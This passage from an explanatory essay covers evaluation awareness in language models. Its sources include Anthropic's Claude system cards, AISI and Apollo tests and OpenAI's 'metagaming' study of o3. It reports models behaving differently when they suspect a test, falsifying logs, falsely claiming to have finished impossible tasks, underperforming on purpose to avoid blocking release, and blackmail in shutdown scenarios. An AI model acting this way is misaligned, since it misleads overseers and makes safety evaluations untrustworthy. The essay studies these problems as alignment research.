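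Some evidence suggests that training on such scenarios had this effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report published with the model, states that the model refused or questioned the situation as suspicious in about 13% of automated audit transcripts. Anthropic suspects this is connected to its decision to extend safety training to behaviour similar to that tested in the audits. In tests by AISI, an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found clear references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

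Anthropic also compared the model's internal activity early and late in post-training. On honeypot prompts very similar to those in its training, the feature that rose most was associated with fake or suspicious content, while features barely changed on ordinary documents. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so at least part of its good behaviour depended on seeing the situation as artificial. But even under the most damaging suppression, it behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, similarly argues that this awareness is not the main cause of the better scores, because the model also improved in situations it couldn't have distinguished from real use.

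According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other released Claude model trained on honeypots of this kind. Anthropic didn't publish the model's full results on the blackmail tests. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic explains that the model often recognised the scenarios and that the company didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour.

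### Other explanations

The nearest thing to an experiment is the training of Claude Opus 4.5, from which Anthropic removed the honeypot scenarios and other material that it suspected of encouraging awareness of being tested. Anthropic added nothing to discourage that awareness directly. An early version of the model mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training the rate had risen to a similar level. Suppressing the internal features related to this awareness changed the model's behaviour less than it had changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though the two suppression experiments differed in their details.

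Honeypots therefore can't be the only cause. Anthropic thinks part of the cause is that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' prompts, and testing is one possible motive. If so, advice prompts built around temptation could contribute to the same problem, even though they don't look like honeypots.

OpenAI found that awareness of being tested can rise without any safety prompts. It studied a stage of training for o3, a reasoning model, that came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, mentions of being in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests. OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about how someone outside the described situation will score or monitor a task. Metagaming increased on both safety tests and engineering tasks, and in one test it rose while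 the length of the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. It probably increased because thinking about the scoring helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of task.

Later training, including safety training, had very uneven effects on this reasoning.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
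| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | not reported |
| Underperforming when a high score would block release | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model stopped thinking about the scoring or only that it stopped writing such thoughts down. Frequent metagaming didn't make the model safe. In several tests, misaligned actions stayed common throughout the earlier training while metagaming increased.

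Hobbhahn suggests in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came from safety training, while most of the awareness in OpenAI's model came from training on abilities. He also describes a small safety-training run in which awareness rose even though his team had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Filtering the responses this way can't remove clues in the prompts, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

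The models' ability to recognise tests may have changed less than their tendency to mention them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when AISI asked it directly whether a situation was a test, and OpenAI found no significant improvement in a similar ability during its training run. Anthropic reports significantly higher rates of stated test awareness for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

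None of these comparisons changes only the training scenarios and then measures recognition. The evidence that honeypots affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 is suggestive, and awareness can clearly arise without them.

### Whether to train on the decisions that matter most

*Teaching Claude Why* recommends training on varied material that differs from the tests. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, argues that the training data should include the dangerous decisions themselves. A developer might generate scenarios in which a user argues that the model should escape human control, or the model realises it could steer people towards outcomes they would like. The essay compares relying on chatbot training for such decisions to training a vision system on ordinary metal forks and then showing it a two-pronged wooden one from below.

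It distinguishes two ways to broaden a training set. One is to add new kinds of decision. The other is to vary the context of each decision, such as its length, details and setting, so that the model learns to ignore what doesn't matter. Even a small proportion of such scenarios might help, and would add little to the cost of training.

The essay also warns that the approach could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards it for pursuing power, a few scenarios in which it says it wants none would conflict with the rest. A model that reasons well might eventually conclude that those scenarios misdescribed its goals. The proposal therefore depends on making the added scenarios consistent with what the rest of the training rewards.

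Anthropic extended Claude Sonnet 4.5's training to high-stakes decisions, and the model became more inclined to mention tests, which is a discouraging precedent for broader training. The honeypots may have been too similar, though. They all combined a strong goal, a threat to it and an unethical way to avoid the threat, and a model can learn to recognise that structure. More varied contexts might prevent this, but only if the generator can make them convincing. The earlier results on model-written audits suggest that this is hard for scenarios such as a threatened shutdown, where there are few real records to copy.

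Leaving those decisions out is also risky, because the developer then depends entirely on generalisation for the cases with the worst consequences. The advice data are somewhat encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues tested only a few kinds of misconduct, in mid-sized and small models. They say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss.

As a precaution, developers can measure a model's evaluation awareness along with its behavior. In their trial on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training set that significantly increased evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests. Hobbhahn worries that attempts to reduce awareness will only make it less visible, in which case a check based on what the model writes would not detect it.

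Suspicion can also affect people who aren't testing anything. In samples of recent use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These low rates are averages over mostly ordinary requests. If a tenant writes that her partner has hidden her passport and is reading her email, the assistant may have seen such situations almost entirely in generated scenarios. If it has learned to doubt such messages, she could be one of the few users whose messages it mistakes for a test.
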